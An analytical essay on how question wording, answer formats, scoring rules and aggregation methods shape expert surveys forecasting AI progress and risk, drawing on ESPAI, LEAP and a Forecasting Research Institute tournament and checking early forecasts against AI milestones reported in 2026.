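Even with a clear definition, respondents have to turn their opinion into an answer, and the survey limits the form that answer can take. They may have to give a percentage or odds, read examples first, or choose among prewritten scenarios. Most of the evidence on these design choices comes from questions about AI risk and about progress by 2030, but timeline surveys require the same choices.

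### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which experts and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who reported the results in 2023, also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the median graduate put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% and the chance of AI causing it at 2%.

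In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the team showed people ten examples of known probabilities and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after examples | Ratio |
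|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both formats allow any answer, but they make different answers easy to give. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely can write 1%, the smallest whole percentage above zero, which is 150,000 times the median given as odds. Matching that median would require writing 0.0000067%. In the odds version, anyone who thinks extinction is less likely than the example of a given baby becoming president only has to pick a number above 10 million. Both medians in the odds version are slightly above that number.

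The follow-up changed the unit and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. A better experiment would use four groups: percentages with examples, percentages without, odds with examples, and odds without. The examples can be written in either unit, since the lightning risk is about 0.0003%. Testing common events as examples, such as rolling a five with a die, would also help. If people still gave odds in the millions after reading about dice, the unit would be the more likely cause.

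Karger's team gave the odds version only to the public, so we don't know how much it would have changed experts' answers. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' quantitative training and knowledge of the subject may protect them from this effect. The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI. Its superforecasters gave 0.38%, which at least shows that superforecasters don't limit themselves to whole percentages. But even if experts were far less sensitive than the public, their answers could still change a lot. If asking for odds divided the AI experts' 3% by 600, a thousandth of the factor for the public, the result would be 1 in 20,000.

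Grace and colleagues also note that ESPAI respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of disaster, although they presumably had more practice with small probabilities. On the extinction questions, the median was 9% among those who had thought a lot about AI risk and 5% among those who had thought little about it. This is weak evidence, because people may think a lot about AI risk because it worries them. The report's tables on extremely bad outcomes don't help either, because two of them contradict each other if they describe the same people. In one, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave such outcomes a probability above 10%, but in the other, the median for those who had thought more is 5%.

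In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's forecasts could be too high or too low. Track records don't settle the matter, because participants' accuracy on short-term questions had no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The discussion *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests using comparative judgments. A respondent could say whether extinction is more or less likely than some familiar event instead of giving a number.

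### Whether this is only a problem with small numbers

A critic of LEAP cited the odds result as proof that wording matters. A LEAP author replied that it was the wrong kind of example, because framing is mainly about how a question is phrased, while the odds result reflects a problem with measuring low probabilities. People have little experience with chances far below 1%, so they may answer badly even when the question is phrased well.

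For timelines, this objection is largely right. ESPAI's analysts average probabilities, and an average depends on differences in percentage points, not ratios. If everyone in a group changed their answer from 5% to 1 in 15 million, the average would fall by only five points. Similarly, if those who gave full automation a 2% chance within 20 years really meant one in a million, the combined curve would hardly change. Trouble with tiny probabilities therefore can't explain why asking for years instead of probabilities changed the median chance of HLMI by 2043 by 20 points, or why the averages for all tasks and all occupations in that year were 23 points apart.

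For extinction risk, however, the ratio between the two answers matters. With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. A government comparing extinction risk with other dangers would reach opposite conclusions from the two answers.

The examples may also affect answers outside the range of small probabilities. They gave respondents numbers on the same scale as the answer, and a survey could do the same with dates. ESPAI nearly does this by listing jobs before the occupation question.

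### Three questions about extinction

ESPAI's own questions about extinction varied the event instead of the unit. In 2023, each respondent got one of three versions at random. All three versions concerned human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, both labeled "catastrophe" in the table.

| Question | Answers | Gave 10% or more | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause a catastrophe | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
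| Human inability to control advanced AI causes a catastrophe | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause a catastrophe within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

Fewer people gave a probability of 10% or more when the question asked about a catastrophe within 100 years, as expected, since that can't be more likely than a catastrophe at any time. But the median was 10% for the question about losing control and 5% for the broad question that includes it. These medians are inconsistent, because the broad question also covers AI catastrophes with other causes, such as a deliberate attack, and can't have a lower probability.

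The medians exaggerate the conflict, though. Answers cluster at round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps to 10% once half of the group answers 10% or more. In the control group 51% did, compared with 47% in the broad group. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a difference of four points or more roughly one time in ten. The 2022 results had the same order, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the evidence is still far weaker than for the gap between tasks and occupations.

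If the difference is real, support theory may explain it, since the control question names a specific way for things to go wrong. Or some respondents may have assumed that humans would be unable to control AI. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that humans lose control and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do. Her answer to the control question should then be 10%. If she reads it as asking what happens once humans can't control AI, she will answer 50%, which is consistent with her beliefs.

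Every respondent also answered a related question, which asked them to assume that HLMI would exist and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". "Extremely bad" covers extinction and other terrible outcomes, so it should usually get at least as much probability as the narrower catastrophe. Yet only 38% of respondents gave it 10% or more, compared with 41% to 51% for the three versions above. Since each person answered this question and one of the three, someone could use the public data to count how many people gave the narrower catastrophe a higher probability.

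The number of options may have contributed. In 2005 Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described a bias they called partition dependence. People dividing probability among options tend to start from equal shares and adjust too little, so their answers depend on how the question divides the possibilities. An equal share is 20% with five options, but 50% in a direct yes-or-no question about a catastrophe. If people start from equal shares, they should give the catastrophe a higher probability in the direct question, and they did. The effect is small at best, since the median for "extremely bad" was also 5%.

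### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

Partition dependence is a bigger worry for a question in LEAP's first survey that offered only three options. The organizers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked which scenario would best match reality. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance, leaving 49% for moderate progress.

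The slow scenario still includes much progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person around eight hours. It can write a three-minute song as good as a major label's, plan and book a week's family vacation, and unload a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional human help. It rarely finds new solutions to hard problems, and fully self-driving cars don't exist.

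Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* that the panel's lowest scenario is already close to general AI, so people who expected little progress had no suitable option. The worry is anchoring, as with the dates offered in ESPAI's fixed-years format. If the lowest option already describes a capable assistant, respondents may take it as the lowest reasonable forecast and raise their own. Bouchard would have preferred a lowest scenario in which progress more or less stops.

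The LEAP author replied that the question asked for the best match, so a respondent who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could still choose it. The author added that the panelists were sophisticated enough to understand this, and that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse. The team had tested a version with a section on current capabilities. The author also reported that some people thought AI had reached the slow scenario by November 2025.

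The "best matching" wording gives everyone a valid answer, but partition dependence remains because it also affects questions whose options cover every possibility. Suppose a respondent's answer gives 30% weight to an equal split across the options and 70% to her own view. The table shows what her answer would be if the organizers added a fourth option for less progress than in the slow scenario.

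| Outcome by 2030 | Her own view | Answer with three options | Answer with four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than the slow scenario | 20% | counted as slow | 21.5% |
| Slow | 20% | 38% | 21.5% |
| Moderate | 45% | 41.5% | 39% |
| Rapid | 15% | 20.5% | 18% |

Adding the fourth option raises her total for slow progress or less from 38% to 43%, though her view of AI has not changed. The strength of the bias in this example is invented, but the published averages are consistent with a much stronger one. If equal shares made up 69% of the answers, experts who gave rapid progress no chance would still have reported a 23% chance of it.

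Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the Forecasting Research Institute, defended the question. He argued that respondents gave the slow scenario 28%, so they evidently didn't see it as a wildly unrealistic floor. He also argued that if the options had biased them strongly, their answers should conflict with their answers to LEAP's other questions, many of which allowed very low forecasts. Bouchard replied that answers to only one version of a question can't show whether its wording biased them. If respondents had given the slow scenario 95%, a defender could have said that they had seen through the framing.

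Bouchard is right about the 28%, which is consistent with either a strong bias or no bias. Tereick's second argument is better, because a conflict with answers to the other questions would be evidence of bias. However, neither found a good way to compare the answers. Tereick agreed that the question could have included an option for progress that falls short of all three scenarios.

The dispute also showed how differently people read the same description. Bouchard saw near-general AI in the slow scenario, while Tereick thought most of the abilities it described were close to what AI could already do in 2025. Murphy and colleagues summarized the scenario as a plateau near current levels, with few improvements. So two panelists who both chose "slow" may have expected quite different things.

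LEAP has promised to share results from its framing tests. A simple test for this question would show the fourth answer option to only half of the panel.

### When a share of votes becomes a probability

The wording of the LEAP question caused a separate problem. Respondents forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but Murphy and colleagues reported these predicted vote shares as the experts' probabilities that each scenario would occur.

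titotal, a writer on the EA Forum, used an example to show why the two numbers differ. An expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, she expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid". If it isn't, she still expects 20% of them to choose it, because people will disagree about what happened. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361,

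or about 36%. Anyone who reports this as her probability of rapid progress overstates it by 13 percentage points.

LEAP scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is the average, 36%. That forecast will miss either way, since the share will be 90% or 20%, but squared error penalizes one large miss more than several small ones. Her expected squared error is about 868 with a forecast of 36% and 1,127 with 20%. If LEAP used absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, because that is the share she expects in the more likely case. The same beliefs can therefore lead to a forecast of 36% or 20%, depending on a scoring rule that few respondents are likely to think about in the middle of a long survey.

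The calculation also works backward. If *a* is the share choosing "rapid" when progress is rapid and *b* the share when it isn't, an expected share *S* implies a probability of

p = (S − b) / (a − b).

The published 23% is therefore compatible with very different beliefs about AI.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Probability of rapid progress implied by a 23% forecast |
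|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 10% | 26% |

The share and the probability must agree only in the first row, where the panel is unanimous and always right. A panel might come close to that when asked whether a volcano has erupted, an example Bouchard used. It is much less likely to do so when choosing among three long descriptions of AI, which people already read differently.

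Some respondents probably gave their own probability of each scenario anyway. The question and its scenarios fill three and a half pages, and nothing at the end repeats what respondents should estimate. One panelist, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted he had misunderstood what the numbers meant. titotal also found that a footnote in the original report described yet another question, about the probability that panelists would choose a scenario.

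By early December 2025, the team had corrected the report. It now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but it can't show how many respondents understood the question that way.

The team asked about votes because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a vote gives the organizers something definite to score. Karger also argued that even someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can give a useful forecast of what the other panelists will say. titotal replied that one number can't separate a belief about AI from a belief about the panel. Someone who expects half of the panelists to choose "rapid" may think rapid progress is 50% likely and trust the panel completely, or may think the panelists will choose at random.

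titotal's solution is to ask for both. Respondents would first give their own probability of each scenario, then the chance that it will be the panel's most common choice, and finally the share of panelists who would agree if it came true. The organizers could score the last two, and readers would get the experts' own probabilities from the first. The survey would be longer, but titotal suggests dropping one of the scored questions if that is too much. LEAP's later question about AGI already asks for the chance of a majority vote instead of the size of the vote, though this too depends partly on what forecasters think of the panel.

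Karger objected that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which was supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the error doesn't discredit the whole report. But only a few of the report's 18 questions concerned the overall pace of AI progress, so readers who wanted a single number for that pace were likely to quote this one.

### An extra example that changed nothing

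Some changes to a question don't affect the answers. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, 1,329 people were asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with how much it does now. The question defined this research as work mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI, and gave four examples, including research on long-term existential risks and policy research on how to spread AI's benefits. Half of the respondents also saw a fifth example, methods for finding and reducing bias in AI models.

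Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups that did and didn't see bias mentioned as an example (p = .564). The estimated difference was 0.03 standard deviations. The sample was large enough to give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.14 to 0.08, so the example had at most a small effect on the average answer. It could still have moved some people up and others down by similar amounts. Bias is a familiar problem with today's systems, so mentioning it might have won over people who regard talk of existential risk as speculation, but it might also have put off people who think bias already gets enough attention.

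The lightning and president examples gave people numbers before asking them for a number of their own, whereas the bias example named another kind of research and respondents chose an answer from "much less" to "much more". Respondents had also read four examples by then, so a fifth probably did little to change their idea of safety research. Many may already have had an opinion on the subject, which is less likely for the chance of human extinction by 2100.

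The null result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that ESPAI's list of jobs makes the occupation date later. Respondents had to put a date on each of those jobs, and the task group had no list. A closer test would give one group the safety question with no examples and another group the same question with all five. For timelines, the organizers could similarly add a sixth job to the list. If the date for full automation of labor didn't change, that would suggest respondents had already thought of the hardest cases by the fifth job.

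## Which wording has come closer to events

In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave the two answer formats equal weight and wrote that they did not know whether one was more accurate. As of December 2026, some of the shorter forecasts can be checked. For the milestones that AI has clearly reached, the earlier dates were closer, sometimes by decades. This is weaker evidence for the wordings that produced those dates than it seems, because milestones reached early are the first that can be checked.

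### Two milestones in mathematics

Two of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey concerned research mathematics. In one, a machine gets a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solves one without more input from humans. In the other, machines routinely and autonomously come up with and prove theorems that top journals would publish. The combined forecast gave the first task a 50% chance within 27 years and the second a 50% chance within 22 years.

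In September 2026, a little under three years after the survey, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Benjamin Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

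The table lists these events beside four forecasts. The 2016 date comes from the medians in Levermore (2023), which scores that round's forecasts, and the 2024 date comes from Todd.

| Survey | Milestone | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016, fixed probabilities only | Theorems for top journals | 2066 |
| ESPAI 2023, both formats | Theorems for top journals | 2045 |
| ESPAI 2023, both formats | A long-standing unsolved problem | 2050 |
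| ESPAI December 2024 | A long-standing unsolved problem | about 2054 |

Researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected a solution slightly later than the 2023 respondents had, although they expected HLMI five years earlier. AI Impacts published the 2024 answers in the same month that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

In 2025, LEAP asked about a looser milestone, AI that solves a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assists in solving one. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert gave this a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave at most 30%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions this spread when discussing the limits of expert surveys.

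A strict judge could object that mathematicians steered some of the 2026 proofs. The theorem milestone is also less clearly met than the other milestone, because the famous proofs answered questions that people had posed. But ESPAI counts a task as feasible once a top lab could complete it within a year of deciding to, so a task can be feasible well before anyone does it. A difference of a year or two also matters little for a forecast of 2050.

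An event with a constant yearly chance and a median 27 years away has about a 7% chance of happening within three years, so under the 2023 forecast the result was surprising but not absurd. The two milestones are also closely related, so getting both wrong counts hardly more against the forecast than getting one wrong.

The reports on the 2023 round give only combined forecasts for individual tasks, so we can't tell which format came closer on mathematics. If the formats differed by the same proportion as they did for HLMI, the fixed-probabilities forecast would have been about 19 years and the fixed-years forecast about 38. Both would have been much too late, the first by about 16 years and the second by about 35. Using only the fixed-probabilities format would have removed less than half of the combined forecast's error.

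### The 2016 forecasts, ten years on

In February 2023, Levermore, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 narrow tasks. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for a task that AI had done and 0 for one it hadn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

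He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, while the experts had expected about 9 by then. Their score was 0.21. To see whether their dates were too late or too early, he also scored imaginary forecasters who gave the same answers with every date moved.

| Dates compared with the experts' own | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Unchanged | 0.21 |
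| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 |

A score of 0.21 is unimpressive, because someone who knew that 10 tasks would be done, but not which ones, could have scored almost the same by giving each a 31% chance. As of early 2023, the pattern in the table gave no reason to prefer earlier dates. Grace and colleagues report that researchers' forecasts from 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those from 2016 for 15 of 18 tasks.

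Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the nearest date in the fixed-years format was still more than three years away. But he compared the two formats on ten tasks, and the fixed-years forecast was later for five, the same for three and earlier for two. The format effect is therefore less regular for narrow tasks than for HLMI. He judged that AI had done three of the ten tasks by 2023. The fixed-probabilities forecast was earlier, and therefore closer, for two of these, transcribing speech and explaining moves in a computer game. The two forecasts were the same for the third, making a video of a scene from a new angle.

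The ten-year date in the fixed-years format arrived in 2026. AI Impacts lists the median answers for jobs in both formats, so they can be compared directly. For retail salespeople, the fixed-probabilities figure below is a linear interpolation between two medians.

| Automatable by 2026 | Fixed years | Implied by fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 50% | 50% |
| Retail salesperson | 30% | about 34% |
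| Surgeon | 5% | 10% |
| AI researcher | 0% | under 10% |
| All occupations | 0% | under 10% |
| Every task | 1% | under 10% |

Machines could not do every task or every occupation by 2026, so the question format that produced later dates was closer on both. Its advantage is tiny because both groups thought these events were unlikely so soon. The outcome for truck drivers doesn't affect this comparison because forecasts were 50% under both formats.

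For one narrow task, producing a song good enough for the US Top 40, the median date for a 50% chance was 10 years away in the fixed-probabilities format. In the other format, the median probability at 10 years was 27.5%. If a lab could produce such a song by 2026, the squared errors are 0.25 for the first format and 0.53 for the second. If not, they are 0.25 and 0.08. Whether a song is "good enough" is a matter of judgment, so the choice of judge could change which format scores better.

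### Forecasts for the past 18 months

Todd's October 2026 review covers more recent forecasts. He compared an article he wrote in March 2025, the predictions he made as a LEAP panelist that August, and other groups' predictions with what had happened since.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
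| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both tests had been higher than most. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, was among the most accurate forecasts, and events have moved at 70–90% of its pace.

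Three of Todd's own formal forecasts fell within the ranges he gave, and two were much too slow. His median for AI revenue may turn out too high. He also gave only a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing original insight.

One of his explanations is that people misjudge trends that are steady on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects another two points after the first rise will give a number that is far too low. Asking when a score will reach 20% might avoid this mistake, or might just lead forecasters to get the date wrong instead.

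LEAP's questions about time horizons, which are measured by the AI testing organization METR, allow a rough check. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert three hours. In the same spring 2026 survey as its AGI question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how long the longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year and when it would reach eight hours.

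The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. An expert forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the experts' median date for that was 2030.

| Group | Horizon forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours at the same pace | Date given for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | autumn 2027 | 2030 |
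| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | autumn 2027 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | end of 2027 | 2037 |

Many people may have answered the two questions separately, extending the recent trend for one and picking a comfortably distant date for the other. The panelists could instead have expected progress to slow down, but this seems less likely because the public's answers would require an extreme slowdown, from doubling in about eight months to doubling in about seven years.

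On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That passed the public's forecast for December and nearly reached the experts'. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of 2026 and considered this on track in October. If he is right, eight hours will be less than one doubling away, and the forecasts of length will have come much closer to events than the forecasts of a date. Asking for a date gave later forecasts here, whereas it gave earlier ones in ESPAI. The formats differ slightly, since LEAP asked for a length and not a probability, but the result suggests that asking for a date doesn't always give earlier answers.

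### Why early scores favor early dates

Suppose a survey covers 100 milestones. One wording gives each a median date 10 years away, and the other gives 20 years. The 20-year median is exactly right, and every milestone has a constant yearly chance of arriving that gives it a 50% probability of arriving within 20 years. As each milestone arrives, someone records which median was closer.

| Years since the survey | Milestones reached | Closer to 10 years | Closer to 20 years |
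|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| 30 | 65 | 41 | 24 |
| When all have arrived | 100 | 41 | 59 |

After three years, the wrong wording has given the closer forecast for all ten milestones that have arrived. The right wording can't give the closer forecast for any milestone that arrives before year 15, because that milestone will be closer to 10 years than to 20. The mathematics milestones are in the first row of this table. They could be compared in 2026 with a forecast of 22 or 27 years only because they arrived early.

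Counting the milestones that haven't arrived as well fixes this. If the yearly chance is also constant under the earlier wording, that wording gives each milestone a 19% probability of arriving within three years, and the later wording gives 10%. With 10 of the 100 reached, the Brier scores are about 0.098 for the earlier wording and 0.090 for the later one, so the later wording, which is the right one here, now scores slightly better.

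Levermore's method does this, since he included the 22 tasks that AI had not yet done. Todd's review is less open to bias than a list of surprising breakthroughs, because most of its forecasts were for fixed dates and he also reports where he may have been too optimistic. But some of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, and he wrote in October. He could already mark a forecast as too low if results had exceeded it, but he couldn't mark one as too high until December.

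However, the selection of examples can't explain everything. If the forecasts had been about right, some measures should have fallen short of them by the end of 2025, but none of those Todd reports for that date did. The misses on FrontierMath and unsolved problems are also so large that they are hard to attribute to selection. The evidence suggests that most groups underestimated the pace of progress in this period. That would make any wording that produces earlier dates look more accurate, whether or not it helps people report what they believe.

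### Single tasks and whole occupations

The proofs of 2026 show that researchers' forecasts for two hard tasks were much too late. The same people might be too late on all tasks, on all occupations or on both, so the proofs do not show whether 2047 or 2116 was the better date. HLMI hasn't arrived yet, but this hardly counts against the task question's forecast, which gave it only a 10% chance by 2027. Suppose the occupation question implied a 2% chance by then. If HLMI still hadn't arrived, someone who began with even odds between the two forecasts would now give about 48% to the task forecast and 52% to the occupation forecast.

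Mathematicians are a good test case because ESPAI respondents named computing and mathematical jobs more often than any others as among the last to be automated. Proving a famous conjecture was thought to be among the hardest parts of a mathematician's job, which also includes deciding which questions deserve years of work, supervising students and judging other people's papers. If machines can soon do all of that better and more cheaply, the respondents who named mathematicians were badly wrong about the job as well as the task. The "occupation" wording will have described a more demanding milestone than the job's best-known task if machines can't do so for decades.

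Broader evidence on tasks can also be read both ways. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers evaluated AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from O*NET. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will succeed on most text-based tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030.

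Mertens and colleagues found that AI improves across many tasks at once and seldom jumps ahead on a narrow set. This makes a 69-year delay between AI doing nearly all tasks and doing the last ones less plausible, because AI would be improving at the last ones too. But the study left out tasks that a language model can't attempt, which are the ones most likely to delay the automation of a whole job. It also counted work of minimally sufficient quality as a success, while ESPAI requires machines to be better than human workers.

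Test results may also overstate how well AI does ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real research work is messier than benchmark tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completed with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This supports the idea that a job contains difficulties that a list of neat tasks leaves out. It could equally mean that the benchmark tasks were easy ones, in which case the date for the task question should also be later.

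AI research may be the first occupation to provide a clear result. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) consider a superhuman AI researcher to exist roughly when a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In November 2026 they all forecast that this would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. In 2016, the median respondent who named dates put the automation of AI researchers in 2066, and the median respondent who gave probabilities put a 1% chance on it by 2036. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI research, one of the occupations that ESPAI respondents expected to last longest, will be automated 20 years before the 2047 date for all tasks.

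A single job wouldn't settle the matter, but the delay between tasks and jobs across many occupations could.

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Jobs become automatable within a year or two of the last of their tasks | The two questions are about nearly the same event, and the gap comes mostly from wording |
| Machines can do every listed task in a job but not the job itself for a decade or more | Respondents had good reason to give occupations a later date |
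| Jobs become automatable while machines still fail at some of their tasks | Employers can reorganize work around the remaining tasks, and the occupation date is too late |

Employment figures can't supply these observations. Todd notes that AI had no large effect on employment or GDP by October 2026, as he and most other forecasters had expected. But both ESPAI questions are about what machines could do, not whom employers still pay. Researchers would need trials in which machines do a whole job unaided for months, at a known cost.

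They would also have to choose the jobs and list their tasks in advance. Otherwise the first results would come from jobs that are easy to automate, where the delay is probably short, and answers to the occupation question would look too late for the same reason that late dates for mathematics do now. Even finding a typical delay of two years across 20 jobs would not show how long the last occupation takes.

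## How to combine answers to different wordings

Nobody can tell yet whether 2047 or 2116 is the better forecast, so anyone using the survey now has to decide how to handle both dates. Grace and colleagues report the answers about tasks and occupations separately. Adamczewski pools them into a single forecast. The LEAP team prefers to ask many precise questions and score the answers later. Others think expert dates deserve little weight, however they are combined.

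### What a larger sample can't fix

Suppose for now that both questions are about the same event, which will happen *T* years after the survey. Person *i*'s answer to wording *j* is then

xᵢⱼ = T + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ.

Here *b* is the wording bias, which affects everyone who gets that wording, and *e* is personal noise, which differs from person to person and averages out to zero. If *n* people answer and their noise has a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error of their average answer is

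bⱼ² + σ²/n.

Only the second term gets smaller as more people answer. The table shows what happens if a wording makes everyone's answer 20 years too late and personal noise has a standard deviation of 40 years.

| Respondents | Typical error from noise alone | Typical error including the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 years | 23.7 years |
| 100 | 4.0 years | 20.4 years |
| 1,714 | 1.0 years | 20.0 years |
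| 100,000 | 0.1 years | 20.0 years |

Grace and colleagues point out that in other settings the average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate. But the usual argument for the wisdom of crowds assumes that people's judgments are independent and unbiased, as Murphy and colleagues mention in a footnote. People who all read the same question share any bias it causes.

Averaging many answers reduces the effect of personal differences but not the effect of wording. Among respondents who gave probabilities in 2023, the average chance of success within 20 years was 35% for all tasks and 12% for all occupations. The middle 70% of individual answers ran from 4% to 75% for tasks and from 0% to 30% for occupations. If we treat each of these ranges as two standard deviations wide, wording accounts for only about a seventh of the variance in individual answers. In an average over hundreds of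 people, personal differences shrink to a standard error of about one percentage point, but the 23-point gap between the wordings remains.

### Averaging probabilities, odds or years

ESPAI's published curves show the ordinary average of respondents' probabilities for each year. This average barely changes when a small probability becomes much smaller. Adamczewski illustrates this with two pairs of forecasts and compares the ordinary average with the geometric mean of the odds, which some forecasting researchers recommend.

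| Forecasts | Average of the probabilities | Geometric mean of the odds, as a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 1% means odds of 1 to 99. To get the geometric mean, we multiply the two odds and take the square root, which gives 1 to √(9 × 99), or about 1 to 30, a probability of 3.2%. If the forecaster who said 1% says 0.1% instead, the result becomes 1 to √(9 × 999), or about 1 to 95, a probability of about 1.0%. The ordinary average only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%, even though one forecaster now thinks the event is a tenth as likely.

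If a forecaster has good reasons for answering 0.1%, the ordinary average throws away information because it barely reflects how low her number is. But if she just wanted to write something very small, the geometric mean gives a careless answer a lot of influence.

The geometric mean of odds is mostly unusable for ESPAI. Many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and many fitted curves come so close to these values that a computer rounds to them. A single 0% makes the combined probability 0%, unless another answer is 100%, in which case the result is undefined.

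Adamczewski tried replacing the most extreme probabilities with milder ones, such as raising everything below 1% to 1%. The result depends heavily on where the limit is set, so he doesn't recommend this for a headline figure. But it shows roughly how much the ordinary average discounts extreme views. The ordinary average is close to the geometric mean calculated with every probability below 10% counted as 10% and every probability above 90% counted as 90%. He considers that much discounting excessive, because the survey itself asks half of its respondents for the years in which their probability would reach 10% and 90%.

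Another option is to average the years, but extreme answers can make the mean useless. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few people wrote "never" or something close to it.

The median can handle such answers, and Adamczewski chose it for his own forecast, though he has "very low" confidence that it improves on the ordinary average. He likes it because the median of the probabilities and the median of the years give the same curve. He suspects that this is a theorem but hasn't proved it. There is a short proof for an odd number of steadily rising curves. A person's curve has reached 80% by 2103 if and only if that person's 80% year is 2103 or earlier. So the year in which half of the respondents have reached 80% is the same whether we take the median of their probabilities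 or of their years.

When experts divide 100% among several possible outcomes, the medians for those outcomes may not add up to 100%. Suppose three experts divide it among slow, moderate and rapid progress as 70–20–10, 10–70–20 and 20–10–70. The median for each scenario is 20%, so the three medians add up to 60%. Murphy and colleagues therefore use averages for their scenario questions.

### Polarized answers and "never"

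With two forecasts, the median and the mean are identical. They differ most when opinion splits into two camps, as it does for full automation of labor around 2080 and 2100. For example, 100 people might each give a probability of either 5% or 95% for a certain year.

| People who say 95% | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 5% |
| 49 | 49% | 5% |
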